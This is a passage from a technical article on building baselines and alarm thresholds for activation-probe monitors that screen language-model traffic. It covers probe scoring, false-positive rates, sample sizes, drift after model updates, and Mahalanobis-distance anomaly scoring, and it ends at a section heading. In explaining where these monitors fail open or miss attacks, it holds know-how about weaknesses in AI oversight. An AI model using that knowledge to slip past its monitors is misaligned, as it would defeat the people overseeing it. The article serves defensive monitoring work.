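# Establishing normal baselines for language models' internal states across tasks, users and model updates

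## What a baseline of internal states is and what changes it

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are its internal states, which developers now use for monitoring. A small program reads the states while the model works on a request and raises an alarm if they resemble the states that go with, for example, an attempt to write malware. To decide how close a resemblance should raise the alarm, the developer needs a baseline, which is a record of the states during ordinary, harmless use.

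Baselines go out of date because people start asking for different things, new customers arrive, and the developer replaces the model every few months. A monitor with an outdated baseline keeps running, but it may raise far too many alarms or too few, and the operator can't tell which from its output.

### Hidden states, probes and scores

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer receives a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token and outputs a revised one. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In a small open model, it might hold 4,096 numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything to a person on their own, but together they carry information about the token and the text before it. The word "injection" therefore gets a different hidden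 state in a question about vaccines than in a question about databases.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects one property from hidden states. To build one, a developer collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs both through the model, saves the hidden states, and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a single layer from the middle of the model. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's hidden state by the weights and averages over the prompt:

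$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights from training, and $s$ is the score. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the examples that had the property. Because the score is an average, one harmful sentence in a very long prompt barely changes it. Other probes instead take the highest score over short stretches of text.

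Probes require little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states they read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Reading hidden states in a live service takes some engineering because most tools for doing so come from offline research. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that runs probes inside the programs that serve models to the public. The operator specifies which layers and token positions to read. A probe can run in the path of the response, where it can stop a request before the next token appears, or alongside it, where it adds no delay.

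Google's Gemini is the best-documented case of such monitors in use. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and write that the findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI also confirmed deployments in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was using probes to monitor Claude as it generated responses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, as of September a probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and that model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" on two of that family's three models, Sol and Terra, that can intervene while the model is still generating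 an answer. OpenAI has since said that these classifiers detect cyber abuse, among other things.

### Thresholds and what they cost

The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm for every input that scores at or above it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that trigger an alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of inputs with the targeted property that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional detection. When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

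Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive input scores above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can miss a shift in the baseline that changes which prompts a monitor flags. Suppose three benign prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and two harmful ones score 2.5 and 4. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6. A monitor that flags scores of 3.5 or higher would flag no benign prompts and one of the two harmful ones. If every score rises by 1, the AUROC is still 5/6, but the monitor flags a third of the benign prompts and both harmful ones.

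Real monitors can also rank cases well but perform poorly as alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested one on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. The monitor had a high AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0%. The test had two fewer positive cases than its plan required, so the exact detection rate is uncertain, but a monitor working as intended would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

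Small changes in the false-positive rate matter because harmful requests are rare. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million benign requests a day. If the service also receives 100 harmful requests and the monitor catches 75 of them, 75 of the 10,075 alarms are real, or about 0.7%. If the baseline then shifts and the false-positive rate rises to 2%, there are 20,000 false alarms and the real share drops below 0.4%, even though the monitor still catches 75 harmful requests.

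A hundred harmful requests in a million is a plausible order of magnitude. OpenAI forecast that about 86 in every million conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, though that figure counts the model's outputs rather than users' requests. The 1% rate would be high if every alarm blocked a user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier safeguard refused only 0.38% of production traffic, and that this rate, along with a 23% increase in compute, limited its usefulness in deployment. Developers sometimes accept higher rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on average under 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards, and that some of the requests that did so were harmless. That figure covers all the safeguards together, and a session can contain many requests.

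The consequences of an alarm depend on how the system responds to it. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, 10,000 false alarms mean 10,000 extra runs of the second classifier. These only add to the operator's computing bill, where a doubling would be visible. A downward drift in scores is worse and harder to notice, because harmful requests stop reaching the second stage and the operator sees only a drop in workload.

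When a model works as an agent, one task may give the monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If harmless tasks have 50 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, about 40% of those tasks will raise at least one. The true figure is probably lower because steps within a task tend to resemble each other, but it can't be calculated from the rate per step alone. For this reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues for measuring alarms per request or per task.

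### Two kinds of baseline

A monitor's baseline can consist of hidden states or scores. Both kinds of baseline start from a reference set, a stored collection of benign prompts, but they fail in different ways.

A hidden-state baseline records the average of the vectors and how widely they spread around it in each direction. The monitor then uses one of several formulas to score a new input by its distance from this baseline. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the reference set without needing examples of what to look for. It is appealing largely because it might catch a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

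This kind of monitor needs a lot of benign data. A vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and a few thousand prompts with one vector each are too few to estimate them without simplifying assumptions. The larger problem is that being unusual is different from being harmful. The first request in Welsh that a service receives is unusual and almost certainly harmless. A polite request for help with a phishing email may look to the monitor like any other request for help with an email.

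A score baseline is much simpler. It belongs to a trained probe, so someone has already collected labelled examples of what the probe should detect. The operator runs the reference set through the model and the probe, which gives one score per prompt, and sets the threshold so that the desired share of benign scores reaches it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies a setup in which the operator does this once, for a target of 1%, and then freezes the threshold. With 1,000 benign prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold.

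One number per prompt is easier to describe than thousands, but there can still be too few prompts. On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold and concluded that they could not support even a 10% false-positive target. Even if the true false-positive rate were 12%, all 23 cases would pass without an alarm about one time in twenty.

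The choice of benign prompts matters as much as the number. At one fixed threshold, the main Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so its false-positive rate depends on how much of each the traffic contains. Adding benign data also can't make a baseline of probe scores cover every kind of misuse, because a probe for cyberattacks is little help in detecting financial fraud unless the two produce similar hidden states.

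The two kinds of baseline overlap in practice. A distance from normal is a score, and someone has to choose the distance that triggers an alarm. A hidden-state monitor therefore also needs a score baseline, and anything that shifts benign scores will disrupt it too.

### What moves a baseline

Four things can move either kind of baseline: the inputs, the users, the model's weights, and the set-up that serves the model.

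A model's inputs can change even when the model stays the same. A service that mostly answered short questions may be processing entire code repositories a few months later. Kramár and colleagues designed their tests around such shifts. They trained on random traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, using only coding prompts for the ordinary short traffic in the test. They also tested on benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and on long conversations about security that never turn malicious. These are all normal uses, but each can produce a different distribution of scores.

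Users of the same service differ in what they ask for. A security analyst may request exploit code every working day, but the same request would be unusual from a schoolteacher. A baseline pooled over all users describes the average traffic and may describe any one user poorly. The mix of users can also change suddenly when a large customer signs up. Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.1, and benign traffic probably differs between the two.

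Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, changes the hidden states that the same prompt produces. A model update is any change to the deployed model, such as a new release, further post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), fine-tuning on extra data, or quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Updates come often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the system card for 5.1, and OpenAI says it continually iterates on its models.

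Shire and Kim measured how this can affect an unchanged probe and threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates to public models, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The service with a million benign requests a day would then have about 151,000 false alarms daily. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. They say a guardrail "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" when the rate falls to half or less. They also say that their study assumes the operator leaves the probe and threshold alone through an update, and that a careful operator would not do this.

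The serving set-up can change a model's hidden states even when the weights and the user's words stay the same. Most services put a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. Because a hidden state reflects the tokens before it, rewording those instructions changes the states for everything the user types afterwards. Changing the chat template, the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, has a similar effect. Numerical precision and hardware affect the states through rounding. For example, different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get very slightly different totals. This effect is probably small compared with that of a new model, but it matters more when many benign scores lie close to the monitor's threshold. The monitor's own code can also affect the recorded states. Serving programs process many users' requests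 in one batch, and Khatri's library has to match each row of the batch to the right request and token. An error in that step would attribute one user's hidden states to another.

These causes are hard to separate after the fact. Shire and Kim tested their updates in two groups of nine comparisons. The frozen threshold failed closed in eight comparisons in the first group; in the second, it failed closed in two and open in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update. An operator who ships a new model and a new chat template on the same day will have the same problem unless someone also runs the reference set with only one of the two changed.

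## Choosing what to record and which examples count as normal

A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 hidden states for a prompt of 500 tokens, and most monitors use only a small fraction of them. Before recording a baseline, the operator has to choose a layer, a set of tokens and an input format. If any of these changes later, the operator has to record the baseline again. For example, a threshold set on scores from layer 14 doesn't apply to scores from layer 20.

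### Layers and tokens

Most probes, like those of Kramár and colleagues, read a single layer near the middle of the model. To choose a layer, Shire and Kim trained probes at every second layer and kept the one whose probes ranked held-out prompts best, averaged over five training runs. In their open models, most of which have 32 layers, the chosen layer was always between 12 and 18. They used only the old model to choose it, as an operator would have to, because the update doesn't exist yet when the monitor goes live.

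The exact layer may not matter much. Safety probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reached close to 100% accuracy at many layers, although that was on their training data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained a probe that could weigh every layer, and no single layer dominated when it classified toxic chat messages. A probe on one layer therefore probably loses some evidence. Recording more layers takes more storage, though, and makes a hidden-state baseline much harder to estimate. Joining two layers of 4,096 numbers each raises the number of variances and covariances from 8.4 million to about 34 million.

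The choice of tokens seems to matter more. Each hidden state reflects the tokens before it, so the last one can summarise the whole prompt. A monitor can also average over the user's message or over all tokens, or take the maximum of each number in the hidden state across tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared such rules in 20 domains. The mean AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for an average over the model's response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for an average over all tokens. Moving the probe to a different point within the same layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, but the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

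Choosing how to combine tokens is harder for long prompts, and none of the texts in the 20-domain comparison exceeded 512 tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of attacks buried in long prompts. One that took the highest point of a running average missed only 1.73%, but it flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts, against 0.5% for the plain average. Long prompts are more likely to trigger such a probe because they contain many more stretches that could score high. The probe they selected averages over windows of 10 tokens, using learned weights that favor relevant tokens, and takes the highest window. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long benign prompts. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a simpler version with windows of 16 tokens. Benign scores tend to rise with prompt length under any rule that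 takes the highest window, so the reference set needs long prompts if the service receives them.

Activations recorded at tokens in the model's answer can reflect its output rather than the state that led to it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) tested probes on a model that handles both images and text. At the first token of the answer, a probe on the earliest layer scored 66.1% in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. At the last token of the prompt, it scored 25.0%, no better than chance. The first answer token already encodes the answer, so the probe was detecting the output. A baseline that mixes prompt and answer tokens would have the same problem.

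### Raw text or the chat template

Researchers often feed a model the bare prompt, while a chat service wraps it in a template and usually adds a system prompt. For their first group of updates, Shire and Kim used raw text and averaged over every token. This kept the input the same before and after each update, so a new template couldn't change the scores. For the second group, they used each chat model's own template and averaged over only the tokens of the user's message.

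A deployed monitor needs a baseline recorded with the template and system prompt in place, because its inputs will include them. Averaging over only the user's tokens leaves out the template's tokens, but they still influence the hidden states of the text that follows. The last token of a templated prompt usually belongs to the template, often to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It is the same token every time, so any difference in its hidden state must come from the text before it. This may be why probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* did better at such markers than at the last token the model had generated.

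An update can change the prompt format as well as the model. In three of the nine updates in Shire and Kim's second group, the same user message reached the new model in a different form. Llama 3.1 added a default system block, Qwen2.5 changed the wording of its default system prompt, and one OLMo model went from raw text to a chat template. These three results also depended on which tokens the probe read. After the Llama update, the false-positive rate more than doubled when the probe read the average over the user's message, but fell to half its old value or less when it read the last token. Shire and Kim chose the layer again for the last-token probe, so the token position may not explain the whole difference.

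### What to store

Recording hidden states adds almost no delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured no added delay for a single request to a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Storage is the larger burden. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so storing one vector per prompt for 10,000 prompts takes 82 megabytes. If each prompt has 500 tokens, storing a vector for every token takes 41 gigabytes per layer, or 1.3 terabytes for 32 layers. Shire and Kim's stored states and scores filled 209 gibibytes.

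Kramár and colleagues recommend saving hidden states to disk for probes that read one layer, because this makes it much faster to try new probe designs. They note that *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose probes read many layers, recommends recomputing the states during training. *FearCaut-Qwen* instead keeps only running statistics, storing each vector position's average size, a 10-bin histogram and how often it is among the layer's top 1%. These statistics take very little space, but they can't be used later to try a different token rule.

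The operator also has to keep the prompts, because stored scores describe the old model and the same benign prompts must be run again to find out how the new one scores them. Shire and Kim explicitly require this for resetting a threshold after an update. Rerunning 1,000 stored prompts takes one pass through the new model.

"The prompt" here means everything the model received, including the system prompt, earlier turns, attached files and the results of any tools. It should be stored with the model version, template, layer, token rule and numerical precision. The old scores are still worth keeping because they can be compared with new ones prompt by prompt. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, can confirm that two texts are identical, but it can't replace the stored prompt because the prompt can't be rerun from it.

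### Composing the reference set

The reference set should resemble the traffic the monitor will see. The simplest way to do this is to sample requests at random over a period long enough to include weekends and the end of the month. Kramár and colleagues combined random chat and coding traffic with examples from Gemini's post-training data. They chose the threshold without using any of their harmless security questions. At the rates already given for their main probe (6.71% on those questions and 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts), a service where 2% of benign requests concern security would have a false-positive rate of 0.82%, rising to 1.9% if that share grew to 20%. An operator who labels the reference prompts by topic can recalculate the rate whenever the mix of traffic changes.

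Live traffic contains many repeated prompts, which can skew the threshold. If an automated client sent 50 copies of one high-scoring prompt, they could make up the entire top 1% of a set of 5,000, and that one prompt would determine the threshold. It makes sense to store the prompt once with a count, because the copies are real requests that would cause real alarms but provide only one independent piece of evidence about how benign prompts score.

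Copies that appear in both training and test data can also make a monitor look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attack prompts, made by inserting harmful requests into code, but 1,711 matched requests in the training data. That left 436 for a clean test. Searching for identical text misses some copies. Shire and Kim put each cluster of near-duplicates in their second group into a single split, but across the whole study, eight pairs that differed only in capitals and spacing were still divided between splits. The effect on measured performance may be small. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that 207 of 969 test requests in a published dataset also appeared in its training set. Removing them lowered one probe's detection rate from 71.9% to 70.7%.

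Benign prompts are used to train the probe, set the threshold and test the result, and no prompt should be used for more than one of these. Training lowers the scores of the benign prompts it uses, so a threshold set on those prompts would be too low and would flag more new prompts than intended. Shire and Kim trained each probe on up to 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the threshold on 1,000 or 5,000 other benign prompts and measured the false-positive rate on 2,000 or 6,000 more.

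Operators usually have far more benign examples than harmful ones, and the surplus can help with training too. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negatives (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared.

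The extra negatives did not clearly help on unfamiliar text. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email spam probes on text messages, the AUROC rose by 0.012 but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3.1 points. Probes trained on many benign examples from one source may learn features specific to that source as well as the property they should detect. Spam is also easy for modern models to recognise, so these gains may not carry over to subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

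Random traffic will contain some harmful prompts. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average, which hardly matters. If 1% are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. A good probe gives these the highest scores, so they fill the top 1% of the sample, which determines a 1% threshold. Shire and Kim deliberately added the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest until they made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt set. With the threshold recalculated from that set, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. Accidental contamination should usually do less damage, because the harmful prompts won't all have such extreme scores.

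Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring prompts before using the set. For 5,000 prompts, the top 2% is only 100 texts. The reviewer should remove the harmful prompts and keep harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. Deleting the harmless ones would lower the threshold, and similar requests would then set off false alarms in live use.

Privacy rules may limit how long an operator can keep users' text, or forbid keeping it. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from their traffic samples. Removing it changes the tokens slightly, so the scores may differ from those of the original requests. It would be sensible to compare the two sets of scores before deleting the originals. Storing hidden states instead doesn't clearly solve the problem, because they carry information about the text and can't be run through a new model.

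Public datasets avoid the privacy problem, but their prompts may differ from those the service receives. Shire and Kim used public datasets and note that attackers can read them too. They also cite a concurrent study in which resetting a threshold worked only if the benign prompts came from the population on which the threshold was originally validated. As a compromise, the service could ask some users for permission to keep their prompts, although those who agree may not be typical.

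The reference set also has to stay out of later training data. A model trained on the stored prompts may represent them differently from new ones, which would make them a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Overlap is easy to miss. Before fine-tuning on HH-harmless, a public set of conversations, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 training examples whose prompts also appeared in their own data. But they compared only each conversation's main prompt, and by the end of the longest run the model had trained on 810 conversations that contained 763 of their evaluation prompts in other turns. Their conclusions held when they excluded the affected prompts. An operator who fine-tunes on customer conversations should search every turn, since the reference set probably comes from those same conversations.

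### How many benign prompts a threshold needs

With 1,000 benign prompts, a target false-positive rate of 1% and no tied scores, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Exactly 1% of the stored prompts score at or above it, but the rate among future benign prompts depends on which prompts were in the sample.

A standard formula gives the size of this error. If each of $n$ independent benign prompts has probability $p$ of reaching a given score, the expected number that do is $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

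$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate, $np$ is 10 and the relative error is about 32%. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The table shows how this error affects the actual false-positive rate when the operator aims for 1%.

| Benign prompts | Scores at or above the threshold | Relative error | True rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
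| 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 14% | 0.74% to 1.29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.81% to 1.20% |

On a service with a million benign requests a day, a threshold set using 1,000 prompts could plausibly produce between 4,800 and 17,000 false alarms a day, even if neither the model nor its users changed. To depend less on a single sample, Shire and Kim split their benign prompts into threshold-setting and test sets in 1,000 different ways and averaged the results. Averaging makes a research result more stable, but a live monitor uses only one threshold, so its false alarm rate still depends on the sample used to set it.

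A threshold set this way is also too low about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They chose each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign examples in its dataset exceeded it. For only about half of the thresholds was the true rate among all benign examples below 5%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, did no better.

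Tong and colleagues work in the Neyman-Pearson framework, in which the operator sets a limit on one kind of error and then minimizes the other. Their method chooses a stricter threshold to keep the false-positive rate within the limit at a stated confidence level. The strictest threshold it can choose is the highest benign score in the sample, with an alarm only for scores above it. The sample must therefore include enough benign prompts for that threshold to meet the limit at the stated confidence level.

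Take the score that exactly 1% of all benign prompts reach. If at least one of the $n$ sampled prompts reaches it, the sample's highest score is a safe threshold, because no more than 1% of future benign prompts will exceed it. The method fails only if every sampled prompt falls short, which has probability $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

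The operator therefore needs at least 299 benign prompts. A 5% limit needs 59, a 10% limit needs 29, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995.

These are minimums, and a threshold at the highest benign score may miss many harmful prompts. More data allows a lower threshold with the same guarantee. The operator can use the fifth-highest score with 1,000 prompts, the 39th-highest with 5,000 and the 84th-highest with 10,000. For a 1% target, 5,000 to 10,000 benign prompts seems reasonable, though 1,000 is usable if the operator can tolerate a rate well above or below the target.

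All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent and come from the same population as future traffic. A thousand prompts from 50 long conversations provide much less evidence than a thousand from different users, and few users send enough prompts to support their own threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* handles repeated measurements by keeping only the highest score among each task's safe attempts and setting the threshold on those maxima. This makes the sample smaller, but it measures how often a harmless task would raise any alarm.

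### How locked thresholds performed

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds with 95% confidence and locked them before measuring results on separate test data. The table gives the results for probes that read only hidden states. The first two rows concern whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation and whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, the probe predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web agent will fail at its task.

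| Setting | Independent benign cases | 5% target: false positives / detected | 10% target: false positives / detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the high-stakes row, the sample of 69 benign cases was too small to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at any threshold below the highest benign score. Using that score as the threshold produced far fewer false alarms than the operator had allowed for, but the probe missed half of the positive cases. A larger sample would have permitted a lower threshold.

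More benign data can't help a probe if its scores for benign and positive examples overlap too much. In the refusal setting, using more of the available data to set the threshold did not raise detection to the study's 80% requirement.

AgentDojo had enough benign cases for a valid threshold at 10%, but 14 of the 75 benign test cases raised an alarm. If the test cases had come from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.17%. The two sets of cases almost certainly differed, even though the model, probe and threshold were the same. An operator can check for this mismatch before launch by applying the threshold to a fresh sample of live traffic without acting on the alarms. If far more than the target share of requests reach the threshold, and a reviewer finds that most of those flagged are harmless, the reference set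 doesn't represent the traffic.

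## Scoring how unusual a hidden state is

Without labelled examples to train a probe, an operator can still score a new hidden state by its distance from the reference set. Euclidean distance from the average works badly because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so a state that is far from the average in a high-variance direction may still be ordinary.

### Mahalanobis distance

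Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each step in units of the reference data's own spread in that direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new hidden state, $\mu$ is the mean of the reference set, and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every number in the vector and the covariance of every pair. Researchers often leave out the square root, which doesn't change how the states rank.

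Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the reference set had a mean of (0, 0), variances of 100 and 1, and no correlation. The point (10, 0) would then be at a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{100/100} = 1$ from the mean, and (0, 5) would be at a distance of $\sqrt{25/1} = 5$. So (10, 0) is much less unusual, even though it is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance.

If the reference data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), 1% of them lie at a distance of 3.03 or more, so an operator aiming for a 1% false alarm rate would set the threshold at 3.03. Suppose customers then start using the service for a harmless new task whose hidden states centre on (0, 4). A typical input for that task scores 4, and if the task's inputs spread as widely as the reference data, about 87% of them trigger an alarm.

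The Gaussian assumption is built into the score. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian to the hidden states of individual tokens at each layer of three older language models. They show that

$$d^2 = 2G - D\log(2\pi) - \log|\Sigma|$$

where $G$ is the negative log-likelihood of the hidden state under that Gaussian and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Everything after $2G$ is constant, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable a single Gaussian makes them.

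Hidden states from ordinary traffic may form several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) shows in a case from machine translation. If chat requests form one cluster and code another, the mean may fall between them, and a hidden state there scores close to 0 even though no ordinary input produces one like it. One remedy is to compute a mean for each task and use the distance to the nearest one. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes this method for classifiers, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. In the two-dimensional example, adding a mean at (0, 4) lowers the new task's typical score to 0, but the operator has to know about the task and have prompts from it.

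### Thousands of directions and the relative distance

With 4,096 directions, one unusual displacement is easy to miss. Squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction:

$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $l_i$ is the displacement from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the reference variance along it. The directions are the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. For Gaussian data each term averages 1, so an ordinary hidden state has a squared distance of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A displacement of five standard deviations in one direction, which stood out clearly in the example, adds only 25.

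Ren and colleagues saw this dilution in a test on images. The unusual images differed from ordinary ones only in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the sum over all the other directions obscured that difference.

Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the squared distance to a broader background set:

$$d^2_{\text{rel}} = d^2_{\text{ref}} - d^2_{\text{background}}$$

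Directions cancel out if the two sets have the same mean and spread along them. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted this method to summarisation and translation models. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over all tokens. For summarisation, they took the background data from C4, a large collection of English web text.

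If the background in the two-dimensional example has the same mean, with variances of 100 and 25, the point (30, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from both sets, so its relative score is 0. The new task's typical input at (0, 4) scores 16 − 0.64, or 15.36. The relative distance removes the effect of the uninformative direction, but the harmless task still gets a high score.

If the reference and background sets have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel and the relative distance becomes a linear function of the hidden state, like a linear probe trained to tell the two sets apart. The method therefore assumes that ordinary traffic differs from the background in some useful way. This is reasonable for a news summariser but less so for a general assistant, whose users ask about nearly everything. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose,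 2025) reports that a simplified relative distance did worse than the plain distance in preliminary tests on language models.

Nearly all ordinary Gaussian states in 4,096 dimensions lie in a thin shell between 62 and 66 units from the mean, with almost none closer in. A hidden state at distance 40 would therefore be extremely unusual, but a monitor that flags only large distances would miss it. An operator can catch such cases by also flagging distances below a minimum. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found this kind of shell when they measured plain distances for 10,000 safe texts, each represented by 1,024 numbers.

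### Estimating the covariance

The formula requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and few operators have enough data to estimate it well. A sample of 1,000 vectors varies in at most 999 directions. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have a measured variance of zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

With 5,000 examples, the inverse covariance matrix exists but is unreliable. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the measured variances will range from about 0.009 to 3.6. An ordinary displacement in the direction with the smallest measured variance would then add about 110 times as much to the squared distance as it should. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance would be about 4,100 for the prompts used to fit the matrix and about 22,700 for new benign prompts, so a threshold set on the fitting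 prompts would flag nearly all traffic. With 100,000 examples, the measured variances would range from about 0.64 to 1.45, which is much more usable.

Li and colleagues found that their results stopped improving at about 1,000 sentences of 15 tokens each. They used every token, which gives about 15,000 vectors, or roughly 20 for each of the 768 dimensions in their models. The same ratio in 4,096 dimensions would take about 80,000 vectors. Ren and colleagues fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 documents for summarisation and 100,000 sentences for translation.

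An operator with less data has to simplify the matrix. Shrinkage blends the measured covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha \bar{v} I$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average measured variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Any $\alpha$ above 0 makes the matrix invertible, but shrinkage discards some of the measured information about correlations and differences in spread. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances in the two-dimensional example change from 100 and 1 to about 95 and 6. The distance of (0, 5) falls from 5 to about 2, and the distance of (10, 0) stays close to 1.

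Projection keeps only the directions with the most variance. If the operator kept one direction in the example, (0, 5) would score 0. Ren and colleagues' image test suggests that the leading directions are often the useful ones, but the operator has to choose how many to keep, usually without examples of what the monitor should catch. Johnston and colleagues tried a Mahalanobis distance along only the leading directions. For a related score, they dropped only the directions with zero variance, because they had fewer examples than dimensions. Even then, the monitor can't detect movement in a direction in which the reference set doesn't vary.

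The crudest option is to keep the 4,096 variances and set every covariance to zero. A thousand examples are enough to estimate the variances, but the score then misses unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary on their own.

### Very large coordinates

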